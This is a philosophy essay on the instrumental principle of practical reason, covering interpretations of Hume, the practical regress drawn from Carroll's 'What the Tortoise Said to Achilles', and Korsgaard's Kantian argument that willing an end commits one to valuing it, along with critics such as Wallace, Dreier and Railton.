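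Some readers find the resulting view too implausible to attribute to Hume. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, says Hume's strict account of reasonableness is "not worth taking seriously", and that respect for Hume's intellect makes it hard to believe he took it seriously himself. Millgram replies that if we always interpret philosophers as saying what we already think is right, we will never learn from those who disagree with us. Hume also calls his strict sense of reason the "philosophical" one and the ordinary way of talking improper, which would be odd if he didn't mean it.

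### Criticism that isn't about reason

Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, argues that Hume was an instrumentalist, in the sense that he took reason's only practical function to be identifying the means to people's ends, while something other than reason fixes the ends. An instrumentalist in this sense doesn't have to say that reason *commands* anyone to take the means.

Mason describes Radcliffe's main example. A woman considers cruelty from what Hume calls the general point of view, which corrects for her own position and attachments. She feels displeasure, and so comes to believe that she ought to avoid being cruel. She then works out that to avoid cruelty on this occasion she must not talk about her success in front of a friend who would be jealous, and concludes that she ought not to talk about it. She has reasoned about means to a conclusion about what to do,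 and that conclusion can help cause her silence.

If she reaches this conclusion and boasts anyway, Hume would, on Radcliffe's reading, call her "less than a morally virtuous person" but not irrational. Radcliffe thinks it begs the question to insist that practical reasoning must end in commands that it is irrational to disobey, since Hume was arguing against people who believed this.

That seems fair, but it leaves Radcliffe closer to Millgram than their titles suggest. Both think Hume would find nothing irrational in the boaster, and they disagree mainly about whether her thinking counts as "practical reasoning". Millgram argues that even if reasoning is practical whenever it affects what people do, Hume still wasn't an instrumentalist, because he recognized many other kinds of practical reasoning. For example, Hume thought that inferring what another person feels can make you feel something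 similar, through sympathy.

Radcliffe's example also bears on whether a requirement to take the means depends on the value of the end. The boaster ought to keep quiet because she ought to avoid cruelty. If her end were to win a game of patience, it would not be something she ought to pursue, so no "ought" could carry over to the means. Hume needs a different account for ends like this, and Radcliffe points to his treatment of prudence. Hume says he immediately feels esteem for a man whose "dexterity in business" has got him out of great difficulties. Hume has no special concern for the man's happiness, but through sympathy he approves of the quality because it is useful to the man.

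So Hume can still criticize Joan if she regularly neglects what her own projects need, because she then lacks a quality that people esteem. But this criticism is about her character, and one missed appointment is little evidence of that. The criticism also depends on whether the quality is useful to her. A person whose projects would all ruin her might be better off bungling them, and it isn't clear that Hume would then count the bungling as a defect. The instrumental principle, by contrast, applies even on a single occasion, and whether or not the end is good for the person who has it.

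Other readers look for practical norms in what Hume says about calm passions. These are desires such as kindness to children, love of life and a general appetite for good. They "produce little emotion in the mind", so people mistake them for reason. When calm passions prevail over violent ones, people call it strength of mind. Kong thinks Hume often conflates practical reason with calm passions and strength of mind, because all three refer to a developed, habitual character. Kong argues that Hume did have a conception of practical reason, in which people articulate and assess character and values together. In his view, critics miss it because they expect practical reason to supply authoritative procedures for choosing the right act.

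Hume may well have thought that this kind of assessment guides people. But he introduces calm passions to explain why people wrongly *think* that reason is directing them, so it is awkward to treat these passions as practical reason under another name. Strength of mind also differs from taking the means to one's ends. If violent resentment drives a man to plan and carry out an elaborate revenge, and he takes every necessary step, he satisfies the instrumental principle but lacks strength of mind.

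Mason uses this side of Hume to distinguish two kinds of Humean. "Action-theoretic" Humeans want a general account of reasons for acting, often to show that moral reasons don't bind people regardless of their desires. "Virtue-theoretic" Humeans are more interested in what it is to have a good practical character, with lasting dispositions to think well about what to do. Most contemporary instrumentalists who call themselves Humeans belong to the first group. Mason finds the second approach more promising, and warns that people who detach Hume's view of practical reason from his ethics are likely to mistake him for a sceptic.

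### Reason and reasons

The sceptical reading can also go too far by assuming that if passions can't be contrary to reason in Hume's sense, nothing counts for or against them. Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, takes up Kieran Setiya's 2004 point that by "reason" Hume means the capacity for truth-directed reasoning, which for Hume consists of demonstrative and causal inference. Nowadays "a reason" can mean anything that counts in favour of doing something. David Phillips, whom Dorsey also quotes, adds that something may be incapable of being true or false and still be correct or incorrect.

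Part of what Millgram says is open to a good objection. Millgram moves from the claim that reasoning can't support or oppose an action to the claim that, for Hume, nothing could count as a reason to act. The *Treatise* arguments establish only the first claim, even if we grant all their premises.

Dorsey thinks Hume did believe in reasons that don't depend on what a person happens to desire. On his reading, someone who prefers Pabst Blue Ribbon to Guinness hasn't made an error of reason, but might have made an error of passion. In "Of the Standard of Taste", Hume gives more authority to the responses of art critics who are practised, unprejudiced, good at comparing works and sensitive to fine distinctions. Dorsey argues that Hume treats moral feelings the same way as aesthetic ones, and doesn't separate the feelings with which people judge characters from those that move them to act. If so,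 the standard of taste also applies to motives, and can give a person reason to change them.

The last step of this argument is the least secure. Hume says that taste becomes a motive to action, and even calls it the first spring of desire, but it doesn't follow that good critics have the authority to correct taste both as a judgment and as a motive. Even if Dorsey is right, the standard of taste would establish which things Joan should want, but not that something has gone wrong when she intends to keep the tooth and ignores the dentist. On Dorsey's reading, Hume has norms for ends but no separate norm for means, which is almost the reverse of instrumentalism.

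The passage in the *Enquiry* that looked instrumentalist to Millgram doesn't supply the missing norm. Hume says that a man who is asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. But he can't say why he hates pain, because avoiding it is an ultimate end. Many readers take this to mean that reasons for action always come from ultimate desires. Dorsey thinks that Hume is only explaining why the man acts as he does, not justifying it. On either reading, Hume says nothing here about a man who wants to be healthy, knows that he must exercise, and doesn't.

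Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, defends a view like Dorsey's against John Rawls, who read Hume as having a purely instrumental theory. Tasset locates Hume's norms in the "judicious spectator", an impartial observer whose approval and disapproval set the standard for moral judgements. But by a "normative" theory Tasset means one that deals with the ends of action and not just the means, so this too would be a standard for ends. Tasset acknowledges that it isn't easy to tell whether Hume was sceptical even about instrumental reason. Rawls's reading doesn't show that Hume accepted the instrumental principle either. As Tasset reports it, Rawls's Hume only describes how people fit means to ends, which doesn't commit him to saying that they ought to.

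A different response is to accept that Hume had no theory of rational action and deny that he needed one. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues that Hume's psychology gives a complete account of action. Economists and decision theorists often assume that a rational person's preferences must be consistent. On Sugden's reading, Hume doesn't require this, because he regards desires as basic psychological motivations, not attitudes towards propositions, so the rules of consistency for propositions don't apply to them. Sugden thinks this account fits well with experimental psychology and behavioural economics.

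If Sugden is right, Sturgeon was too quick to dismiss the sceptical Hume. But this defence is hard to extend from desires to intentions. Joan intends *to keep her tooth*, and she believes that she will keep it only if she sees the dentist. Her intention seems to have a content, which is connected to what she believes. If intentions have contents, Hume's reason for saying that they can't conflict with anything no longer works.

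### What instrumentalists can take from Hume

The *Treatise* supports the claim that Hume saw no error of reason in knowingly neglecting the means to one's end. It doesn't support the stronger claim that he considered all actions beyond criticism, since he freely criticized people's characters and may have thought their passions could be mistaken. The *Enquiry* is less clear, and he may have softened his view by then.

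None of this refutes instrumentalism, which can be true even if Hume never held it. Hubin (1999) acknowledges in *What's Special About Humeanism* that Humean theories of practical rationality are not Hume's theory, but calls them its descendants. Finlay doubts that there is any instrumental norm of reason, and in this respect he is closer to the Hume of the *Treatise* than most instrumentalists are.

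Instrumentalists do lose the use of Hume's arguments, which may matter more than losing his support. Hume's argument that ends can't be irrational because desires are neither true nor false would also exempt Joan's failure to go to the dentist from rational criticism, since that failure is neither true nor false either. Instrumentalists therefore need another explanation of why reason can criticize her failure to take the means but not her ends.

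Korsgaard can't use Hume to support the required-ends reading either. Hume argues that reason only discovers truth and falsehood. If that argument works, it eliminates rational requirements to adopt ends in the same step as rational requirements to take means. So he didn't reject the instrumental principle because he noticed that it lacked support from principles about which ends to adopt.

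## Whether the principle could be one more belief or one more end

Joan knows that only the dentist can save her tooth, and she stays at home. On Hume's account she has made no mistake of reason. Anyone who disagrees might suppose that she lacks either the belief that people ought to take the means to their ends or the end of being rational. The instrumental principle would then be a truth for her to learn or an end for her to adopt. Philosophers who doubt that either would help usually appeal to a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll.

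### Achilles and the Tortoise

In the dialogue, published in 1895, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a fragment of Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and he challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical claim, which a person might fail to see, so Achilles writes it down as D. The Tortoise grants D too, and asks what would happen if he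 still refused to accept Z. Achilles says that logic would "take you by the throat". The Tortoise suggests he write that down as well, as E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to Carroll's piece in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the piece as a classic.

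The Tortoise refuses to apply modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and the claim that P implies Q. Achilles offers him only claims, and he can accept any number of them without applying the rule. If Achilles wrote down modus ponens itself, he would only add one more sentence to the notebook. Similarly, a cook who ignores recipes won't do any better with one whose last line tells her to follow the steps above.

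Z still follows from A and B alone. C adds nothing to the proof, though it might help a reader who hadn't noticed the connection. But someone who has accepted A and B can later give one of them up instead of accepting Z. If the Tortoise measured the triangle and found that one side was longer, he would do better to give up B. Similarly, Joan can always give up her end concerning the tooth.

### A Joan who never takes the means

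The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical version of the regress, in which Joan can take the Tortoise's role. Suppose that however clearly she sees what an end requires, she neither takes the means nor gives up the end. A friend tells her that this is irrational and persuades her to adopt a new end, to do whatever instrumental rationality requires. Joan adopts it sincerely, and she sees that she can achieve it today only by deciding to go to the dentist or by giving up on the tooth. She does neither, so she now has two ends that she isn't acting on. If her friend persuades her to adopt a third, to pursue the second one properly, she can fail to act on that too.

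Her friend might try giving her a belief instead. Joan agrees that people ought to take the means to their ends, and that she therefore ought either to go or to give up on the tooth. She adds this to her other beliefs and stays where she is.

In Carroll's story the missing response is a belief and in Joan's it is an intention, but this difference doesn't seem to matter. *Constructivism and particularism* argues that the lesson "carries straight across", because it is about the norms that govern reasoning of any kind.

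Whether a new end would help Joan depends on how stubborn she is. Most people who fail to take the means to one end take the means to plenty of others. If Joan is like them and is only dreading the drill today, a new end might well help. She might take pride in not being a ditherer, and noticing that she is dithering might get her out of the door. But this would work only because she takes the means to this new end. So a person can have being rational as one of her ends, and can believe that she ought to be rational, but the regress shows that following the principle can't consist only in having such an end or belief.

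### Korsgaard's argument against realism

Korsgaard uses the regress to attack realism about norms. A realist thinks that if Joan ought to be coherent, this is a normative fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, Korsgaard imagines a sceptic who asks why she ought to apply this fact to her actions. The realist can reply that it is another normative fact that she ought to apply the first one, but the sceptic can then ask why she ought to apply the second. Korsgaard thinks the realist, like Achilles, keeps adding facts without answering the question.

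The argument belongs to a wider complaint about how realists understand reason. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) describes a view she calls substantive realism, on which the basic items are particular considerations that count in favour of beliefs or actions, and reason is the faculty that recognizes and responds to them. Korsgaard objects that this makes reason receptive, when reasoning is something people *do*. She thinks a rational person follows a requirement as an instruction, rather than merely having attitudes that happen to fit it. In the 1997 paper, too, she criticizes rationalists for failing to explain how the instrumental principle can motivate anyone.

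Korsgaard also thinks that realism makes the existence of reasons suspiciously convenient. People can't decide what to do without reasons, and according to the realist they find some. She says that if reasons didn't exist, we would have to invent them, and she suspects that we do invent them. It would be a mistake to put much weight on this, because a need can be connected to what meets it without either being invented.

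Animals with eyes need light, and they have eyes because there was light to see by. A realist could similarly say that people came to need reasons as they became able to recognize them, but she would then have to explain how they acquired that ability.

Realists also have a direct reply to the regress. They say that for a fact to be normative just is for it to require people to act in some way. Someone who grants that she ought to see the dentist, and then asks why she should do what she ought to do, hasn't understood what she granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this reply and refers readers to Derek Parfit for the wider debate.

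A case in Parfit's *Normativity* helps to show what realists have in mind. A young Swiss guest of the philosopher Richard Hare read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is only to express concern about it. Since the guest was concerned about several things, he cheered up. Parfit thinks Hare missed a sense of "matters" in which whether something matters is a different question from whether anyone cares about it. A realist can likewise distinguish whether Joan ought to go from whether knowing that she ought to will move her.

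The realist reply seems right about the first of these questions. On the second, Korsgaard is right that adding more facts won't make Joan go to the dentist, but a realist needn't think it would. In Carroll's story, Z follows from A and B even if the Tortoise never accepts it, and few readers conclude that there are no facts about what follows from what. Joan's staying at home is no better evidence that there are no facts about what she ought to do.

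Korsgaard might not be troubled by this. According to *Metaethics and Its Discontents*, she grants that the traditional theories she opposes are in some sense true, but objects that they miss the point. On that interpretation, she uses the regress to demand that realists explain what it is to apply a norm, which they can't do by listing more norms.

Korsgaard also faces a regress. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of her book *Self-Constitution*, quotes her worry that if people need a reason to conform to a principle, there must be a further principle behind every principle. She answers that some principles are constitutive of deciding what to do, so nobody who is deciding needs a further reason to follow them. The notice allows that this may be right, but says that she can't assume it while trying to prove that acting requires principles. It also points out that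 people can step back from their principles just as they can from their desires. If Joan can regard her dread of the drill as one more force at work in her, she can regard her commitment to a principle that way too.

### Railton's answer to the sceptic

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, uses the regress against a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, this sceptic wants to know whether being rational would advance her ends, so she already assumes that what would advance her ends bears on what she should do. That assumption commits her to instrumental rationality. She might say that this commitment is only another of her ends, which she can drop as she might drop the plan of learning Greek. Railton replies that "on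 pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours".

The sceptic might not be asking about her ends at all. If Joan asks why she should take the means to keeping a useless tooth, she may be asking whether the tooth is worth the trouble, and she could ask that without supposing that its worth depends on her other ends.

Even if Railton has understood the question correctly, the sceptic can agree that instrumental rationality isn't just another end. The encyclopedia suggests that she could think of it as a disposition or capacity that she exercises on the ends she has. Unlike the stubborn Joan, she does take the means to her ends, so the regress doesn't arise for her. But she can still ask why she should exercise this capacity, just as a gifted mimic can ask whether to do an impression. The encyclopedia cites Ralph Wedgwood for the point that having a capacity doesn't prevent anyone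 from asking this.

Railton could answer that nobody can put this capacity aside so easily. If the sceptic took a drug to get rid of it, she would be exercising it in taking the drug. That seems to show that she can't deliberately rid herself of instrumental rationality without relying on it, but it doesn't show that she has reason to approve of it. Similarly, someone who can't help counting the stairs as he climbs them doesn't thereby have a reason to count them.

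Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's and Dreier's accounts of what the regress proves and offers a more modest one. On this account, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. Because the commitment is about how other attitudes fit together, it can't also be part of one of those attitudes. This explains why giving Joan another end is futile, but it leaves open why she should have the commitment and whether practical reason includes anything else.

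### Dreier's argument that all reasons are instrumental

James Dreier draws the most ambitious conclusion, that accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being receptive to reasons at all. Normally, one person can give another a reason to believe Q by getting her to believe P and to believe that P implies Q. This doesn't work with the Tortoise, who accepts both but refuses to infer Q. Dreier argues that, in the same way, nobody can give practical reasons to a person who refuses to reason from ends to means.

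If Joan were indifferent to morality, she might still acquire the end of being moral, and this would change what she did as long as she took the means to her ends. No new end could change the behavior of someone who was indifferent to the instrumental principle. Dreier concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an endorsement of the desire-based theory.

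*Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (Jollimore 2005) quotes Dreier's own rule, which is about desires. Under this rule, a person who desires something and believes that some action will bring it about ought to perform that action. Since people can't satisfy all their desires, this "ought" can hardly mean more than that there is some reason to act. Even that is a substantial claim about where reasons come from, and the stubborn Joan's case doesn't support it. Her case shows only that more ends can't help someone who never moves from ends to means.

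Jollimore adds that a person can be committed to the principle without acknowledging it, as long as she is motivated to act as it requires. Dreier's argument therefore shows that this motivation is indispensable. But according to the encyclopedia, which cites Jollimore, nothing follows from this about what anyone has reason to do. The parallel conclusion about belief, that people have reason to believe something only if they are disposed to infer it by modus ponens, is doubtful. If Joan's X-rays and her dentist's report both indicate that her tooth is decaying, but she refuses to draw any conclusion from them, she still has good reason to believe that it is, which is why her refusal is a fault.

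Logic is also indispensable, but it isn't the source of every reason for belief. Jollimore observes that purely formal methods need something to work on, which some other method has to provide. He compares moral reasons with scientific evidence. A person who rejects what the sciences support may be foolhardy but not, strictly speaking, irrational, and one could say the same of a person who rejects moral reasons. If so, the fact that Joan could reject morality without falling into a regress doesn't show that morality gives her no reasons.

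Hubin's division of the Humean view into two claims helps show where Dreier's argument goes too far. The first claim is that whoever has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means. The second is that reasons ultimately come from people's desires and other motivating attitudes. Neither claim entails the other, and Hubin thinks that even Kant could accept the first. Dreier needs the second claim, but the regress supports at most the first.

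Hubin thinks that Humean criticism has a special force. A person who learns that she is acting immorally can reply that she doesn't care about morality. Joan can't dismiss criticism based on what she herself cares about in this way, and Hubin calls the charge against her "unshruggable". This gives instrumental reason a special status without implying that there are no other reasons.

But the regress isn't specific to the instrumental principle. Suppose someone judges that she ought to apologize but doesn't intend to. Persuading her that she ought to do what she judges she ought to do won't help, because that is another judgement of the kind she fails to act on. A similar regress can arise wherever rationality requires a person to move from one attitude to another and someone tries to replace that move with an extra attitude.

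### Adding a judgement of value

Dreier uses the regress to support the view that instrumental reason is all there is, while Korsgaard uses it as a step toward an account on which the instrumental principle can't stand alone. Neither conclusion follows without further premises, and they disagree about those premises.

The regress also arises whatever Joan thinks of her end. Suppose she considers her tooth worthless but intends to keep it anyway. If she never takes the means to her ends, giving her another end won't help. Now suppose she judges that there is excellent reason to keep the tooth. That judgement is one more belief, and she can hold it, know that she needs the dentist, and still stay at home. So a defender of the endorsement reading can't explain why a person takes the means to an end by simply adding a judgement of value to the end. The defender can still say that nobody has an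 end without making such a judgement, but that depends on what it is to will an end, which Carroll's dialogue doesn't address.

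## Korsgaard's argument that willing an end means treating it as a reason

Joan's friend could not get her to the dentist by giving her another belief or another end. Perhaps nothing more is needed, because anyone who really wills to keep a tooth is already committed to doing whatever that requires. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, and Korsgaard builds her account on it.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divides the commands of reason into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative requires an action as a means to something a person wills, while a categorical imperative requires an action whatever the person's ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first kind with "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT", which doesn't apply to you if the exam serves none of your ends. Its example of the second, "If someone is drowning nearby,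 offer assistance", also begins with "if" but applies regardless of your ends.

Kant thought hypothetical imperatives were easy to explain. He says that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions", and that this proposition is analytic. An analytic proposition is true because of the concepts in it, as it is true that bachelors are unmarried. Kant's reason is that in willing something, I already think of myself as the cause that will bring it about, and that includes using means. (Korsgaard points out that he should have said the means a person *believes* to be indispensable, since there is nothing incoherent about neglecting a means one has never heard of.)

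If the proposition is analytic, though, it is hard to see how anyone could fall short of it, any more than someone could be a married bachelor. Joan, who stays at home, would not be willing the end of keeping her tooth in Kant's sense. But Kant also says that imperatives address a will that doesn't always do something just because it would be good to do it. So he seems to have the same problem that Korsgaard finds in the empiricists, which is that nobody could break the principle.

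Kant's phrase about reason's decisive influence may mean that the analytic truth concerns only fully rational people, so that the rest of us can fail. Korsgaard thinks this was Kant's view when he wrote the *Groundwork*, and that it explains very little. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant against her, quotes the syllogism to which she reduces it: whoever wills the end wills the means insofar as he is rational; I will the end; therefore I will the means insofar as I am rational, and so I ought to will them. The first premise already contains the claim that reason requires people to take the means, which is what Kant needed to explain. In a passage quoted in Kong's *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012), Korsgaard adds that on this model the "ought" becomes a demand to emulate beings more perfectly rational than we are. Joan could fairly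 ask why she should emulate a being that is never tempted to stay at home.

### Commitment and success

Korsgaard finds a better answer in Kant's later work and adopts it. On this view, willing an end includes a commitment to taking the means, but not actually taking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as describing willing an end as an "inward, volitional act", in which a person prescribes to herself both the end and the means it requires. Similarly, someone who promises to return a book commits himself to returning it. He has still promised even if he keeps the book, because nobody could break a promise if promising included doing what was promised.

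Joan can therefore will to keep her tooth and still stay at home. If she does, she fails to meet a standard she set for herself, so her friend doesn't have to persuade her to adopt it. Korsgaard hopes this account avoids both the empiricist's mistake and the regress objection she raises against realists.

This solution needs some care, because Joan fails even to intend to go to the dentist. If prescribing a means to oneself were the same as intending it, Joan couldn't will the end without intending the means, and irrationality would again be impossible. Korsgaard could answer that Joan prescribes the means under a general description. When Joan decided to keep the tooth, she committed herself to doing whatever that takes. She then learned that it takes a visit to the dentist, but never formed the intention to go.

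Some of Korsgaard's statements are harder to reconcile with this. Kong quotes her as saying that if you do not follow the instrumental principle, you are not willing the end at all. In her 1999 lecture, Korsgaard suggests a weaker claim, that people succeed in determining what they do only *to the extent* that they follow such principles. She compares the principles of reason to the rules of English grammar, which both describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English and guide them in doing it. A speaker can make a mistake and still be speaking English, but someone who followed none of the rules would only be making noises.

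Korsgaard argues that Joan could not commit herself to doing whatever an end requires without having some opinion of its worth. Such a commitment seems possible on the account so far, which doesn't require Joan to value her tooth.

### From commitment to value

Her argument, pieced together from the 1997 paper, runs roughly as follows:

1. Willing an end is different from being moved by one's strongest desire.
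2. It is committing oneself to the end or, as Korsgaard puts it, giving oneself a law.
3. To stay committed in the face of distraction and weakness, a person needs something to say for the end beyond having wanted it yesterday.
4. So she must take the end to be good in some sense, and think there is a reason to pursue it.
5. She can do that only by relying on principles about which ends to adopt.
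6. So if there are no such principles, nothing requires her to take the means.

The first four steps are an argument for the endorsement reading, which holds that anyone who has an end must judge that there is reason to pursue it. The required-ends reading first appears at step 5, where the topic changes from what a person must think about her end to which principles practical reason must contain.

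Step 1 is the least controversial. The guest who freezes on the windowsill suggests that what a person wills can differ from what moves her. In her later work, Korsgaard explains the difference by the human capacity for reflection. According to Garnett's critical notice of *Self-Constitution*, she holds that instincts simply cause other animals to act, whereas people can step back from their desires and choose which to follow. Pendlebury (2025), in *Kantians Desire*, reports that several critics dislike this picture because it makes a person's desires look like alien, brute impulses that have nothing to do with her reason. Some of them also doubt that Korsgaard means it that way. Step 1 doesn't depend on this dispute. Even if Joan's wish to keep her tooth were fully her own and sensible, having it would still be different from deciding to keep the tooth.

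Wallace accepts step 1 but thinks step 2 can mean two things. Korsgaard argues that an action differs from a mere event in someone's body only if the person makes some claim to universality, namely that her reasons would also hold on other occasions of this type. Otherwise nothing would count as her failing to do what she set out to do, and nothing would distinguish her choice from the forces at work in her. Wallace agrees that choosing must leave room for failure, but he thinks a plan is enough for that. If Joan resolves to brush the tooth every night and skips a Tuesday, she has failed by the terms of her plan, whether or not she thinks the plan has anything to be said for it. The plan can also have very little generality, as in Wallace's example of someone who intends to catch *that man* to give him back his hat. So if a "law" is only a plan, step 2 is plausible but doesn't imply that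 the person values anything, whereas if a "law" is a principle about what one has reason to do, step 2 already includes step 4.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, where Korsgaard says that a person who is to remain committed seems to need "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday". This is true to life. When Joan wakes up on the day of her appointment and thinks of the drill, remembering that she wanted to keep her tooth won't help her much, but the thought that it is worth keeping might.

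But Wallace thinks this point applies mainly to plans for the future. Suppose you believe it would be best to spend next Saturday in the office reading admissions files. It would be odd to announce that you intend to stay at home and watch the game, because you would be hoping not to act on your own intention, and you could hardly make other plans around it. The point is much weaker when someone decides to do something now or within the hour, because she may do it before any doubts get in the way. There is also a difference between what would justify Joan in going and what would get her there, which could simply be stubbornness.

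So step 3 is in some difficulty. It is probably right as a generalization about what people usually need to persevere, but then it doesn't support the "must" in step 4. It would support step 4 if it were a claim about what commitment is, but someone who denied step 4 would then have no reason to accept it. People who act against their own judgement seem to be counterexamples, if some of them see nothing at all to be said for what they choose.

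### The heroic existentialist

Korsgaard discusses a "heroic existentialist," who adopts an end without supposing anything is good about it apart from her choosing it. Suppose Joan is like this. She thinks the tooth is useless and wouldn't mind losing it, but she has simply decided to keep it.

Korsgaard replies that even this Joan sees her end as something she has reason to pursue. People find themselves with desires, but Joan chose this end, and Korsgaard holds that in choosing it she endorsed it. Joan doesn't need a further reason, but she must take her own act of will to be normative for her. As Korsgaard puts it in a passage Kong quotes, "your willing the end in a sense makes it good". Wallace observes that Korsgaard seems somewhat unsure whether anyone could really have this attitude.

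Wallace argues that Korsgaard's point is about how choosers must regard their choices, and that she never claims that choosing an end actually creates a reason to pursue it. John Broome reads her as making roughly that claim, which would open her to the charge of bootstrapping. Wallace's reading seems better, since the argument up to step 4 needs nothing stronger.

Wallace doubts even the weaker claim. If Joan asks why she is putting on her coat, she can answer that she resolved to go. Her resolution is more than a desire she had yesterday, and it may be enough to get her out of the door. But unless she is already an existentialist, she won't think that it *justifies* going. Wallace suspects that Korsgaard sees only two possibilities, that desires fix our ends or that we choose our ends by endorsing them, and proposes a third. If people can stand back from their desires when they choose,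 they can also stand back from their inclination to do what they think they should, and choose something else. The ability that makes step 1 true would then count against step 4.

Even if Korsgaard is right about the existentialist, "my choosing gives me a reason" doesn't seem to be the sort of principle that step 5 requires. It is general and about ends, but it can't direct Joan to adopt any end. Before she decides, it gives her no more reason to keep the tooth than to have it pulled, and afterwards it supports whichever she picked.

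How much this matters depends on which of three conclusions Korsgaard wants. In a sentence quoted in *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, she says that "hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones", or at least not without principles that direct us to certain ends, or at least not without "something which gives normative status to our ends". The existentialist's principle provides only the last, but Korsgaard asserts the second in the abstract of her paper. If the existentialist is possible, the second conclusion is wrong, or at least Korsgaard's argument doesn't establish it, because the existentialist sees her ends as having normative status though no principle directed her to adopt them.

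Korsgaard does have a good reason to distrust the existentialist. If choosing an end makes it good, then choosing to drop it presumably stops it from being good. When Joan thinks of the drill and chooses a quiet afternoon instead, her new choice has as much authority as the old one. "I chose this yesterday" then sounds little better than "I wanted this yesterday", which step 3 was supposed to rule out. To hold Joan to anything, a choice must have some authority over her later choices, and the act of choosing alone doesn't explain how it gets that authority.

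But the missing principle might be about *sticking to* one's choices, for example that one shouldn't reopen a decision without new information. Joan could follow that principle with any end. She would then have what she needs to resist the drill, without any principle about what to want.

### From valued ends to required ends

Even if everyone who wills an end takes it to be good, it doesn't follow that anything is good. Similarly, anyone who digs for treasure thinks there might be some, but their digging doesn't mean there is any. Steps 1 to 4 are about what Joan must think, but the conclusion in step 6 is about what practical reason requires of her.

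Korsgaard could settle for a weaker conclusion. If the first four steps are right, nobody can will an end while sincerely believing that there is no reason to pursue any end. If an instrumentalist believed this and decided to go to the dentist anyway, her decision would conflict with her belief. This might be part of what Korsgaard means when she calls instrumentalism incoherent. The result would be interesting, but it would concern whether an agent can *believe* that there are no reasons for ends. There may be none even if people can't help thinking there are.

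Korsgaard would more likely deny the gap, since she doesn't think goodness is a fact that people discover. In *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, which Kong quotes, she says we must be supposing "that rational choice itself makes its object good". If so, willing an end in the right way is enough to give it value, and there is no separate question of whether the person has judged its value correctly. But if people confer value on their ends by choosing them, it is less clear why a principle must first direct them to choose one end rather than another. Korsgaard would answer that only *rational* choice confers value, but steps 1 to 4 don't specify what rational choice requires, and her answer depends on that.

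Step 5 also moves too quickly from reasons to requirements. Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that judgements about reasons are implicitly general. If you conclude that being in the mood for an action film gives you a reason to see the latest John Woo film, you commit yourself to a principle, roughly that people have some reason to see the kind of film they are in the mood for. So a person who takes an end to be good probably relies on some principle about ends. But the principle about films doesn't require anyone to go to the cinema. You could accept it and still stay in and read. The abstract for the 2008 reprint of Korsgaard's paper refers to "required ends", but seeing the film is not a required end.

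A desire-based theorist already has a principle of this permissive kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about the view that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means. If nothing gave people reasons for their ends, there would be no reasons to pass on, and so no practical reasons at all. The encyclopedia lists both Korsgaard and Hubin, who defends a Humean theory, among the philosophers who argue that something more is needed. There is thus fairly wide agreement that strict instrumentalism cannot account for reasons, but this leaves open whether the further principle requires any ends or only permits them.

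Step 6 is also awkward. Korsgaard solved the puzzle about Kant by saying that someone who wills an end prescribes the means to herself. If that is why Joan fails by her own standards when she stays at home, her failure already seems complete, regardless of any principles about teeth. Wallace agrees, arguing that Joan's commitment to *realizing* the end puts pressure on her other attitudes, whether or not she also endorses the end. Korsgaard can reply that a prescription binds only if whoever issued it had the authority to do so, and that people can't just assume they have authority over themselves. This is a serious reply, but it calls for an account of a person's authority over her own conduct, and it isn't obvious that such an account has to include a list of ends.

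### How far away the moral law is

Korsgaard wants to argue for much more than required ends. According to Kong, she traces instrumental and moral reason to a common source, the "autonomous self-government of the rational agent". Kant calls the moral law *the* categorical imperative and states it in several ways. One formula is to act only on maxims, or personal policies, that you could at the same time will to become universal laws. Another is to treat humanity, in yourself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

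*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* separates the arguments by which she tries to reach these formulas. One starts from the spontaneity of the will, and another, the regress argument, is meant to reach the formula about humanity. In the regress, as Kong describes it, a person regards what she chooses as good and asks what makes it good. She finds that it is good only because of something else, such as her wanting it, and that none of her wants is good without further conditions. Since she still makes choices and thinks them good, she must be assuming that rational choice confers value, and so she must value her own power of rational choice. She would still need a reason to value that power in other people.

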